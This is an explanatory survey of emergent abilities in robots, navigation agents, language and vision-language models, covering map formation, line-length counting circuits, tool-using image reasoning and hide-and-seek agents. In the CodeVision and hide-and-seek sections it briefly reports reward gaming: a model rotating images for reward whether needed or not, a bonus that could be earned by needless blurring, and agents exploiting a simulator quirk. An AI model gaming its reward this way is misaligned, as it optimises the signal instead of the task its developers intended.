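Other researchers have put the outside sensors back, usually on the grounds that controllers limited to body sensing cannot anticipate obstacles or plan footholds precisely (*QuadKAN*, 2025). The controller in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) uses outside sensing to adapt its steps in advance and falls back on body sensing when outside sensing is missing or misleading. It took four ANYmal robots through more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, caves and urban underground spaces without a fall.

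### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A walking robot needs to infer only the ground beneath it, but a system finding its way through a house needs information about places it left minutes ago. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, 2023). At each step, an agent could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start, but had no camera or collision sensor. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there, and nothing in its design or reward referred to maps.

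The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. The researchers also scored efficiency as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failures scored as 0.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| With a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |

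The third row is for a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. The program was given the better direction at each wall, which the blind agents had to work out, but its routes were still longer than theirs.

The agents could detect collisions indirectly, because an agent that tries to move forward and moves less than the full 25 cm has probably hit something. A linear probe on an agent's memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Collisions are almost directly readable from the position readings, so a probe on an untrained network's memory might also have been accurate, and the paper reports no such comparison for collisions. But the agents spent most of their time close to walls, which would be hard to explain if they weren't using the collision information.

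The agents also used information from much further back. With a memory of only a single step, they almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's final memory after a completed journey and gave it to a second blind agent with the same starting point and goal. The second agents' efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but this exaggerates the benefit because the second agents attempted only journeys that the first had completed. In a fairer comparison, second agents were 13 percentage points more efficient with the trained agent's memory than with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same route. The trained agent's memory was just as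 useful for the return journey, and some of the second agents' shortcuts ran through places the first agent had never visited, which a stored list of turns could not explain.

The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, showing where the agent could walk within 2.5 metres of its route. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. Training therefore put usable information about the layout into the memory, though the plans were far from exact.

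These plans combine what the agent detected with what the decoder had learned about how houses usually look. When an agent had travelled close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent had found the first wall by bumping into it. If it never touched the second, the decoder added that wall based on typical houses, and would have drawn it even if it didn't exist.

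In another experiment, agents relied almost entirely on recall. The researchers trained them in a single house, where the same coordinates always referred to the same place. These agents stopped following walls and took nearly perfect routes, but they never reached the goal in a new house. Their connection strengths stored the layout of the training house, and they had not learned how to discover the layout of another.

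It is less clear whether agents that can see build such maps. For agents with a depth camera, the decoder's overlap was slightly lower with the trained memory than with the untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), although accuracy on another measure was higher with the trained memory (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution. This is plausible, since an agent that can look at its surroundings again has less need to remember them.

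### What text teaches about the visible world

A language model trained only on text has no body and receives no light. But its training text contains a lot of information about the visible world, because people write about what they see.

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, tested this knowledge by asking GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 without image input to write programs that draw. The programs could draw a row of bicycles or a birthday cake in the shape of a car, but the models had difficulty with textures, exact shapes and digits. The drawings improved when the researchers repeatedly told a model that its code was inaccurate and asked it to do better, although the model never received the picture its code produced. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew almost as well as GPT-4.

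The researchers then trained a vision network only on these drawings, about 80,000 of them blended into 1.3 million images. A linear classifier using the network's activity correctly identified the object in 36.2% of real photographs, out of 1,000 possible categories. The figure was 4.4% for a network with random connection strengths and 55.6% for one trained on real photographs. The drawings evidently contained much correct information about how things look.

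This information is general. When a model draws a frog, no particular frog's colour or posture can affect the drawing. The second half of the study came closer to testing perception. Sharma and colleagues asked people to draw objects and scenes, converted the strokes into code, and asked the models which of five descriptions fitted each drawing. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 scored 23.4% on objects and 21.2% on scenes, which is within the range expected from guessing for samples of 162 and 113 drawings. GPT-3.5 did clearly better than chance on scenes, with 38.0%, but not on objects. The code determined each picture completely, so the models had all the information they needed. They could draw a standard frog but usually couldn't tell from the code what a person had drawn.

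These models are now old, and newer models draw much better through code. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) compared drawings made with code to pictures from OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-1. With one drawing tool, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 92.0% of the comparisons for designs and symbols but only 6.0% for people and other organic subjects. OpenAI's recent models also take images as input, so these results don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

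A model may produce a good drawing from a memorised program. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) therefore asked models to draw objects rotated or upside down without using the programming language's rotation command. The models also had to draw a line along the top of the picture, which showed whether they had understood the instruction. A memorised program for an upright house is little help in drawing a rotated one. Success would show more flexible knowledge of houses, but not perception of any particular house.

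*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) investigated where such knowledge comes from, in more than 100 controlled experiments that varied the training text and model size. The experiments followed models from training on text through the later stages in which developers connect them to images. The paper calls the knowledge a "visual prior" and divides it into a part that helps with perception and a part that helps with reasoning about what is in an image. The reasoning part comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and it grows steadily as the model trains on more of them. The model has this knowledge before it receives any image, but has nothing to apply it to until it is connected to a camera. The knowledge can make that connection more useful, as knowing the usual layout of houses helps someone find the light switch in a new one.

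### Asking a text model to see

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, seem to go further. They gave captions of pictures to Qwen3, a family of language models they describe as trained only on text, and gave the pictures themselves to DINOv2, the vision model trained without labels. They then measured whether the two models organised the material in the same way. For each item i, let N(i) be the k captions whose representations in the language model are most similar to that of caption i, and let N′(i) be the k pictures most similar to picture i in the vision model. The score is the average of

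|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

If k is 10 and the two lists for an item have three members in common, that item contributes 0.3.

The score rose when the prompt included a cue to imagine seeing what the caption described. Without the cue, the model continued the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried-rice dish, with facts about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes. A cue to "hear" also moved the model's representations towards those of a sound model.

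The effect depended on the text the model generated. The cue lowered the score when the researchers measured the representation of the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. Rewriting the generated text without its sensory words also lowered the score, as did adding ten random visual words to each caption. The gain therefore came from descriptions that suited the scene, not simply from visual vocabulary.

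The title is still too strong if perceiving means detecting something. According to the abstract, the model behaves as if it had visual evidence that is "never actually supplied". If the cook in a particular photograph had left out the omelette and the caption didn't mention it, the model would describe an omelette anyway, because the cue brings out its knowledge of how such dishes usually look.

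Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cue helps with questions about pictures. A vision-language model captioned each picture, and a Qwen3 model answered yes-or-no questions from the caption. Telling the Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 over 2,334 questions. Here the answers did depend on the particular picture, but only through its caption. The two models together perceived the picture, with the captioning model as the sensor, and the cue slightly improved the Qwen3 model's use of the caption.

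### How a language model tracks the length of a line

A text-only system can detect facts about its text, including some that look visual to a person. For example, many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and someone writing on a card can see when the next word won't fit. A language model receives only tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and a token's number doesn't reveal how many letters it has. Claude 3.5 Haiku can still break lines in the right place, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how.

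The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. It counts with attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads in the first layer each contribute a rough estimate, based on the number of tokens since the last break, an average of about four characters per token, and a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the total.

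The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten detectors divide the curve, each responding to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts increase. Place cells, which are neurons that respond to an animal's position along a track, divide up space in a similar way.

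A curve is more useful than a straight line because of how an attention head compares two quantities. Roughly, it multiplies their representations together and responds strongly when the result is large. If the count i and the line width k were single numbers, the result would grow with i × k. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 on a line of 50 characters and 4,500 on a line of 100, although it is the shorter line that is nearly full. Suppose instead that each quantity is a point on a circle, at angles ci and ck, and that the head rotates the count forward by a small angle cε. The score is then

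cos(c(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, which helps to keep 150 counts distinct, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. A single head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, because it responds similarly to both. Several heads with different values of ε can do so together.

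Near the end of the network, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not.

The interventions make this convincing. When the researchers removed the six dimensions that carry the count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also used a sentence whose last line had reached 42 characters, leaving too little room for the next word, "aluminum". Without changing the sentence's words, they could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts.

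A linear probe alone would have been misleading. It predicted the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), which suggests that the model stores the count as a single quantity along a straight line. The researchers report that they started with such probes and made little progress.

The model is detecting a present fact, since the character count differs from line to line and the model's behaviour changes with it. It also needs regularities learned in training, such as the length of each token, much as the walking robot needs to have learned how a slip affects its joints. Nobody set out to teach the model to count characters, but its training text included many documents with fixed line widths, and counting helps predict where their lines break.

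Some characters can disrupt this mechanism. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a point where it can make sense to restart the count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminium, keeping the line the same length, the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@". Of 180 character pairs tested, most had only a moderate effect, and those that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols. The researchers compare this to the optical illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. In both cases, a rule that usually helps with measuring length distorts the measurement.

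## Do tools let a model perceive more?

A vision-language model with tools can obtain new signals, whereas a walking robot without cameras can only interpret the ones that reach it. The model might turn a photograph the right way up, enlarge part of it or run a program that estimates distances, and then use the result to answer a question. AI researchers call this "thinking with images".

The model starts with a picture and a question. It writes text, which may include a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a cropping tool and the coordinates of a rectangle. Software around the model recognises the request, crops the picture and adds the result to the conversation. The model continues from the whole conversation so far, and either makes another request or answers the question.

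OpenAI's *thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to work with images as part of their reasoning. In one example, a user gives o3 a photograph of a notebook and asks what is written in it. The model enlarges the writing, sees that it is upside down, rotates and crops it, and reads "4th February – finish roadmap." OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT, but other developers have adopted the technique.

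### New information or more usable information?

Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and contains a street sign 40 pixels wide, with a five-letter name across it. To save computation, the software shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide before the network receives it. Each letter shrinks from 8 pixels wide to 2, which is too few to tell most letters apart. The model can use a tool to crop the area around the sign from the original file. If the crop is 1,000 pixels wide, the software doesn't need to shrink it, so the sign is 40 pixels wide again and the network receives information that the first picture lacked.

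Cropping the shrunken copy of the image would only spread the same 10 pixels over a larger area. Running a depth estimator on that copy doesn't add information about the scene either, because its output depends only on pixels the network already has (the data-processing inequality). The estimator may still be very helpful, since a specialist program can be much better than the network at turning those pixels into distances.

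*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey, groups visual tools by what they do for a model. Some turn a picture into text, some let the model examine details, and others help it reason, for example by drawing on the picture. A tool's group doesn't determine whether it adds information. For example, a program that reads text adds information when it runs on the original file, but not when it runs on the shrunken copy given to the model.

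In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools supply information that a model lacks, using questions that the model got wrong on its own but right with a tool's output. They ran the tool again on the picture as the model receives it, shrunk and then enlarged. If the model still got the answer right, the tool had only processed information that the model already had. If not, they concluded that the tool had supplied missing information. This conclusion depends on the quality of the tool, because a better text reader might have managed with the shrunken picture.

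### How models learn to zoom

OpenAI described o3's image skills as native, meaning they don't rely on separate specialised models. That description doesn't establish whether the company trained o3 specifically to zoom. *DeepEyes* (2025) describes an openly released model that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model developed habits such as searching a picture and comparing its parts. But the researchers chose training questions and rewards that encouraged useful zooming, so zooming was still a target of the training.

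Rewarding only correct answers may not be enough to make a model use tools. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues gave models four tools, for finding objects, zooming, detecting edges and estimating depth. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and −1 otherwise. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the models used the tools less and less. The researchers suggest this happened because the questions didn't require tools and the processed pictures were unfamiliar to the models. They therefore trained the models on about 1,500 demonstrations of tool use written by GPT-4.1 before the reinforcement learning. Even then, tool use declined overall during reinforcement learning, especially object and edge detection.

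The tools seemed to help the smaller of the two models more. On a test of spatial perception, the larger model improved from 74.4% to 84.2% with tools, but the same kind of model reached 83.3% through reinforcement learning without them. The smaller model improved from 72.6% to 81.2% with tools, while its counterpart without tools reached only 72.9%. This second comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the smaller model with tools had also learned from GPT-4.1's demonstrations. The tools sometimes caused errors, as when the object detector labelled a mattress as a pillow and the model wrongly answered a question it could otherwise have solved.

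*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) also found little benefit from tools when it retrained DeepEyes with the released code and tested the model with and without zooming.

| Test | With zooming | Without zooming |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 85.5% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 69.9% | 68.9% |

All three tests consist of questions about small details in high-resolution pictures, so zooming should help. The evaluation allowed up to 16,384 visual tokens per picture. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model underlying this version of DeepEyes, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the limit is about 12.8 million pixels, while a standard 4K picture has about 8.3 million. The network may therefore have received most of these pictures at full resolution. If so, a crop could make details easier to find but couldn't add any that the network hadn't already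 received.

### Rotated pictures and tools nobody asked for

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) say in *Thinking with Programming Vision* that cropping often adds only 2 to 5 percentage points, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match this. To find tasks where tools matter more, they rotated and flipped pictures, as can happen when someone holds a phone sideways or takes a mirrored selfie. Models did badly even at identifying which of five changes had been made to a picture, while people got every case right.

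The changes also made it much harder for models to answer questions about text in pictures. CodeVision-7B, in the last row, is the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers trained to write image-processing code.

| Model | Upright | Rotated 180° | Flipped left to right | Flipped top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 67.9 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
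| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 58.0 | 32.4 | 17.0 |
| CodeVision-7B | 87.2 | 73.1 | 65.1 | 67.4 |

Flipping a picture made its information less usable for these models but didn't destroy it, since a second flip restores the picture exactly. That second flip takes one line of code. The flipping tool therefore gave CodeVision no new information in Shannon's sense, yet CodeVision scored 50 points higher than its base model on pictures flipped top to bottom. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to orientation.

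CodeVision learned first from about 5,000 demonstrations produced with GPT-5, then through reinforcement learning on about 40,000 questions. The researchers had labelled each question with any tools it required, which were always rotations, flips or crops. But because the model could write any code, it also began to change brightness and contrast, blur and sharpen pictures, and detect edges. In one example it combined five operations, three of which had never appeared in the reinforcement-learning data.

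The evidence for these "emergent" tools is mainly a graph and a word cloud. The graph shows that, as training went on, the model earned more reward for correct attempts that used a tool beyond those required. The word cloud contains the names of the extra tools. Neither shows how often a tool such as blurring turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The reward also encouraged this behaviour. An attempt received a bonus whenever it used at least one optional tool and ended in a correct answer. A second bonus depended on comparing eight attempts at the same question. Successful attempts with optional tools received it if attempts with those tools succeeded more often than attempts without them, and at most one attempt without them succeeded. Only the second bonus required some evidence that the tools helped. A model could have received the first by slightly blurring a picture and then answering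 a question it would have got right anyway. A separate penalty discouraged extra turns, but the model could put several operations into one turn.

The model seems to have chosen blurring or edge detection itself, in that no training label specified either. But it was trained to try extra tools in general, and the underlying model had probably already learned about common image-processing commands from code in its earlier training data. To find out whether the model had gained a useful new capacity, the researchers could have removed each extra operation and checked whether the answer changed, or repeated the training without the two bonuses and counted the extra tools again.

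Other parts of the reward had unwanted effects. A version that Guo and colleagues trained without penalties learned to use rotation tools for the reward, whether or not the picture needed them. It correctly rotated one picture by 90 degrees but then kept rotating it, which spoiled the picture and led to a wrong answer.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool?

The most careful measurement comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models that could crop and zoom, and rewarded only correct final answers. Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with this tool, while Qwen3-VL did. At regular points in training, they tested each model on six sets of questions about high-resolution pictures, with and without the tool.

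Let f_with be the change in a model's accuracy since the start of training when it has the tool, and f_without the change when it doesn't. Then

f_with = f_without + Δ_tool,

where Δ_tool is the change in the gap between the two accuracies. For example, suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 52% to 64% with it. The gain with the tool is 12 points. Ten of these also appear without the tool, and the other two come from the gap widening from 2 points to 4.

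To get a single figure for the whole of training, Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of the two parts over time:

tool share = total |Δ_tool| / (total |f_without| + total |Δ_tool|).

The tool accounted for 30% of the change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was change in what the models could do without the tool.

Before the new training, Qwen3-VL already benefited from the tool, averaging 61.2% accuracy with it and 53.0% without it. During training, the model improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank. The 22% figure is not the share of the model's improvement that the tool produced, because the formula ignores whether a change is positive or negative.

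Almost all of the models' improvement in tests without the tool seems to come from practice at answering the questions, rather than from learning to see better by using the tool. To check this, Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool. Qwen2.5-VL then reached 64.4% in tests without the tool, compared with 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%.

How researchers remove a tool can change how much it appears to help. When Ma and colleagues blocked Qwen3-VL's cropping tool but left its description in the instructions, accuracy fell to 40.0%, 13 points lower than when they didn't mention the tool. A study that used the blocked version as its baseline would have overstated the tool's benefit by those 13 points.

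The researchers also separated the tool's benefits from its harms. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When it has the tool, it corrects eight of its 40 mistakes after cropping and one without cropping. It also loses three of its 60 correct answers after cropping and two without cropping, perhaps because the description of the tool distracted it. The net benefit is

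8 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 4 questions.

During training, the harms shrank in both models. The number of mistakes corrected by cropping rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and fell in Qwen3-VL. This is partly because a model makes fewer mistakes as it improves, and those that remain are harder to correct. But even on questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, cropping became little more effective. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

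For many of the sampled questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with a cropping tool available, the tool could have provided useful detail, but the model didn't request it or couldn't use it. Of 100 questions where it hadn't cropped, 82 were judged to need a crop. Of 99 where it had, it chose the wrong region in 52, and in another 37 the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer.

A simple bonus for successful tool use didn't solve this. It made Qwen2.5-VL crop more often, both when cropping helped and when it hurt. The study covers only one tool and two fairly small models, and a more capable model might benefit more from the same tool.

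Two other studies question whether models need the returned pictures. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) intervened on the tool use of six models and found that in many runs the model requested a picture and then made no real use of it. Most of the gain came from a minority of runs in which models called the tool sensibly and used the result. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) trained models to write tool requests but never gave them the resulting pictures. On average, these models scored about as well as models that received the pictures, and they trailed by at most about one percentage point on any test.

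A written request can't supply missing pixels, so if requests alone work nearly as well, missing detail was rarely the main obstacle on those tests. Writing "enlarge the sign on the left" may help by making the model work out where to look. These results don't apply to the 40-pixel sign, because planning can't make a 2-pixel letter readable. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* notes that pictures may matter more on tasks like this, but reports no such advantage on average in its tests.

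### Turning tool output into text

Sometimes a tool produces the right information in a form that the model can't use well, such as a depth map. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) converted such outputs into structured text. They divided each depth map into a grid, listed the nearest and furthest depth in each square, and stated which squares were in front of their neighbours. For two pictures of the same scene, they listed whether each part had moved left or right.

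They tested this on six tasks without training the models any further. These are some of the results for GPT-5 Mini.

| Task | No tool | Tool output as a picture | Tool output as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing views of a scene | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% |
| Judging relative depth | 52.42% | 65.05% | 81.45% |
| Finding the missing jigsaw piece | 76.00% | 66.00% | 91.33% |

For the first two tasks, the text summarizes the tool's output, so it can't contain more information about the scene than that output does. The improvement must come from making the information more usable. Another experiment supports this. When Janjua and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini to convert depth maps into the grid format itself, it did reasonably well on a three-by-three grid, but its ordering of the squares by distance soon became almost random as the grids got finer.

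However, a model can sometimes answer mostly from the text it receives. In the jigsaw test, a program measures how well the edges of each of two candidate pieces match the picture and gives the model the scores. The model can succeed just by choosing the piece with the higher scores. The perceptual capacity then lies almost entirely in the program, and the language model only needs to understand the question and compare numbers. In the depth task, the model also received the coordinates of the points it had to compare, which may explain part of the gain. Giving a model the text without the original picture would show how much its own vision contributed.

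Janjua and colleagues also chose tasks for which a suitable tool already existed, and they chose the tool for each task themselves. A model facing an unfamiliar problem would have to choose a tool on its own, as CodeVision did to some extent.

### Training a tool's effect into the model

If a tool only processes information that the network already has, the network could in principle learn to do the same processing. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do the work of three kinds of tool, which read text, convert charts into tables and locate objects. The model first learned from examples to request a tool and predict what it would return. During reinforcement learning, the software returned the results of requested tools less and less often. When it withheld a result, the model had to write its own version and continue from there. The software still ran the tool out of the model's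 view and rewarded the model for matching its output, as well as for a correct answer. The training also pushed the model's later reasoning towards what it would have written with the real output.

The model received no tool results in the last 100 of the 600 training steps, and its accuracy kept improving. After training, it averaged 74.3% on eleven tests without tools. A model with the same initial training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 70.8%. The new model was also 3.6 times faster than a model that used tools. Some models with real tools still did better on particular tests. On V*, for example, Mini-o3, which can zoom, scored 88.2%, and the new model scored 85.2%.

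Cui and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training with tools has this effect by accident. They looked for questions that a model trained with tools could answer without using them, but that a model trained without tools could not answer. When the tool only processed information the network already had, the share of such questions peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. When the tool supplied missing information, the share stayed at about 2%, which the researchers treat as noise.

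This comparison probably understates the noise. Even without tools, two separately trained models will often disagree on questions they could answer from their input, but they will rarely disagree on questions neither can answer. Comparing two models trained without tools would show how much of the 14% is due to chance. The deliberate method raised the share to 42%, and its higher average accuracy is further evidence that the model learned something from it.

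The limit set by the input is more firmly established. When Cui and colleagues gave the network higher-resolution versions of pictures that had lacked the necessary detail, it learned to answer questions about them correctly almost as often as questions about the other pictures. Training on the original versions had hardly helped. Likewise, a network that receives 10 pixels of the street sign can't learn to recover the other 30, but it may learn to read the sign without cropping if it receives the photograph at full size.

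With this method, the network learns from the tool how to read a chart and can still do so without it. The researchers explicitly rewarded the model for reproducing the tool's output, so this capacity isn't emergent. Ma and colleagues' models also improved without their tool, but the control suggests that the tool contributed little to the improvement.

Cui and colleagues' model still writes tool requests after training, when no tool responds to them. The researchers suggest that writing a request helps the model specify what it needs to find in the picture, which would also help explain why the models that never received a cropped picture did so well.

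## Have simulated agents and robots found actions nobody taught them?

Reinforcement learning systems have to find their own behaviour, so they are an obvious place to look for actions nobody taught them. The best-known example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in 2019.

### Forts, ramps and box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent could move, turn, grab the nearest object, and lock an object so the other team couldn't move it.

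Each game had 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, hiders gained a point at every step when no seeker could see any of them, and lost a point otherwise. Seekers scored the opposite. The only other rule was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents gained nothing directly from touching a box or a ramp.

If the hiders stay out of sight for 80% of the scored steps, their average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If the seekers discover a trick that cuts the hiders' time out of sight to 40%, the average falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the hiders have a lot to gain from a defence. Each team's discovery creates a new problem for the other that no researcher had to design.

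| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

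The counts are approximate. According to another part of the paper, hiders learned to lock the ramps away after 132 million games, or 34 hours of training.

A ramp extends a seeker's range by letting it get over walls it couldn't otherwise cross. Baker and colleagues say that earlier research on tool use explicitly encouraged agents to use tools during training. Their own agents discovered for themselves that boxes and ramps were useful. However, the designers had supplied the ramps and made grabbing and locking single actions, so the agents had to learn when to use them but not how to hold a box steady or fasten it down.

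Riding on boxes, or "box surfing", is a clearer case of an action nobody intended. The researchers had expected the game to end with the locked ramps, but seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, grabbed it and moved off with it beneath them. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a grabbed box moved with them. A person standing on a real box can't drag it across a room this way, so the action depended on a peculiarity of the simulator, much as some of Layzell's evolved circuits depended on his laboratory equipment.

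Changes in reward did not reliably show when the agents had discovered these strategies. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a lone hider. The researchers identified the strategies by watching games and tracking how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

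When the researchers made the layouts less random, fewer strategies appeared, and some were less sophisticated. Training with much smaller batches of experience never converged.

Baker and colleagues tested how well the skills transferred by giving the agents new tasks that involved navigation, construction and keeping track of objects that had gone out of sight. On several tasks, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up better than agents that started from scratch or had previously learned by exploring for its own sake, but the differences were "not drastic". The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to adapt easily to a new task. An agent that reliably builds forts in hide-and-seek therefore has an action capacity in that game, but not necessarily a general ability to build things.

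### Humanoids that turn to look

The hide-and-seek agents received exact positions for the objects in view. In *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Tessler and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human figure that had to rely on head-mounted cameras and on sensing its own body. It had to find an object in a kitchen, pick it up and carry it to a destination. The software coloured the object green in the camera image and drew an arrow at the destination, but the figure started facing a random direction, so both could be out of view.

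After training, the figure looked left and right, sometimes turned in a full circle, and scanned along the counters where objects tended to be. After picking up the object, it looked around for the arrow. Looking around in this way is a clear case of active measurement. In new kitchens with new objects, the figure brought the target into view 95.7% of the time, picked up the right object 80.2% of the time and completed the whole task 53.6% of the time.

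The training came close to asking for this behaviour. One part of the reward was

r = 1 − √(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the figure's gaze and the direction of the target. The reward is 1 when the figure looks straight at the target, 0.29 when it is 60 degrees off, 0 at 90 degrees and −0.41 when it faces the opposite way. The simulator can compute this even when the target is out of view, because it knows where everything is. But the figure can't use the simulator's knowledge to decide which way to turn. It can earn the reward only by looking around until it sees something green, and nobody specified how to do that. As Luo and colleagues point out, a controller that always receives the object's position has no reason to search.

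The researchers say that this reward helped shape searching in the kitchens. They removed it only in a simpler task, where the figure started facing a table with one object on it. The success rate barely changed (89.6% without the reward and 90.1% with it), but that task hardly required searching. Repeating the kitchen training without the reward would show whether the figure can learn to search just because it has to find objects before it can pick them up.

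The 95.7% figure is also hard to judge without a comparison. A program that turned on the spot until something green appeared might do about as well. The learned behaviour is interesting because nobody programmed it, even if searching a kitchen is easy.

The figure's behaviour is also rather rigid. If it fails to grasp an object, it starts following the arrow empty-handed instead of trying again. During training, an attempt ended if the figure wasn't touching the object by a set time, so it had little chance to practise recovering from a missed grasp. The figure was also rewarded for looking at the object until a set time, and then for looking at the arrow.

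Luo and colleagues suggest that the figure learned a second untaught ability, estimating distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. On new objects in the table task, it succeeded 91.8% of the time with two cameras and 90.1% with one. A version that received one camera's picture and exact depth from the simulator scored only 85.2%. The higher score with two cameras is therefore weak evidence that the figure perceives depth, since extra depth information can go with a lower score and the versions used pictures of different sizes. Probing the network for distance would be a more direct test.

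### Learning from recordings of people

A real robot can't practise for hundreds of millions of games. Many robots instead learn to imitate recordings of a person operating a robot by remote control. These recordings are slow and expensive to make. Video of people doing housework is much cheaper, but a person's hand looks and moves differently from a robot's gripper.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used recordings of people as if they came from another kind of robot. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that had already been trained on many robot tasks. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of chores. Software tracked their hands and converted the movements into the format used for the robot's arms. The researchers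 then trained the model further on equal parts of these recordings and robot recordings of similar tasks.

In each test, some important part of the task appeared only in the human recordings.

| Task | Found only in the human recordings | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
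| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | The rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last two measure how many objects the robot placed correctly. The paper's claim that human recordings nearly double performance holds only for the first two tasks; the average over all four rises from about 42% to 66%. In the egg task, the robot could already put eggs into cartons but did not sort them by colour, so 57% is close to chance for two cartons.

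People had demonstrated egg sorting, so the robot did not invent it. More surprisingly, the model could apply human demonstrations to a robot's body although no part of its training explicitly rewarded matching the two. The researchers helped somewhat by describing hand and gripper movements in the same coordinates. They did not estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the model had to learn when to close the gripper from robot recordings alone.

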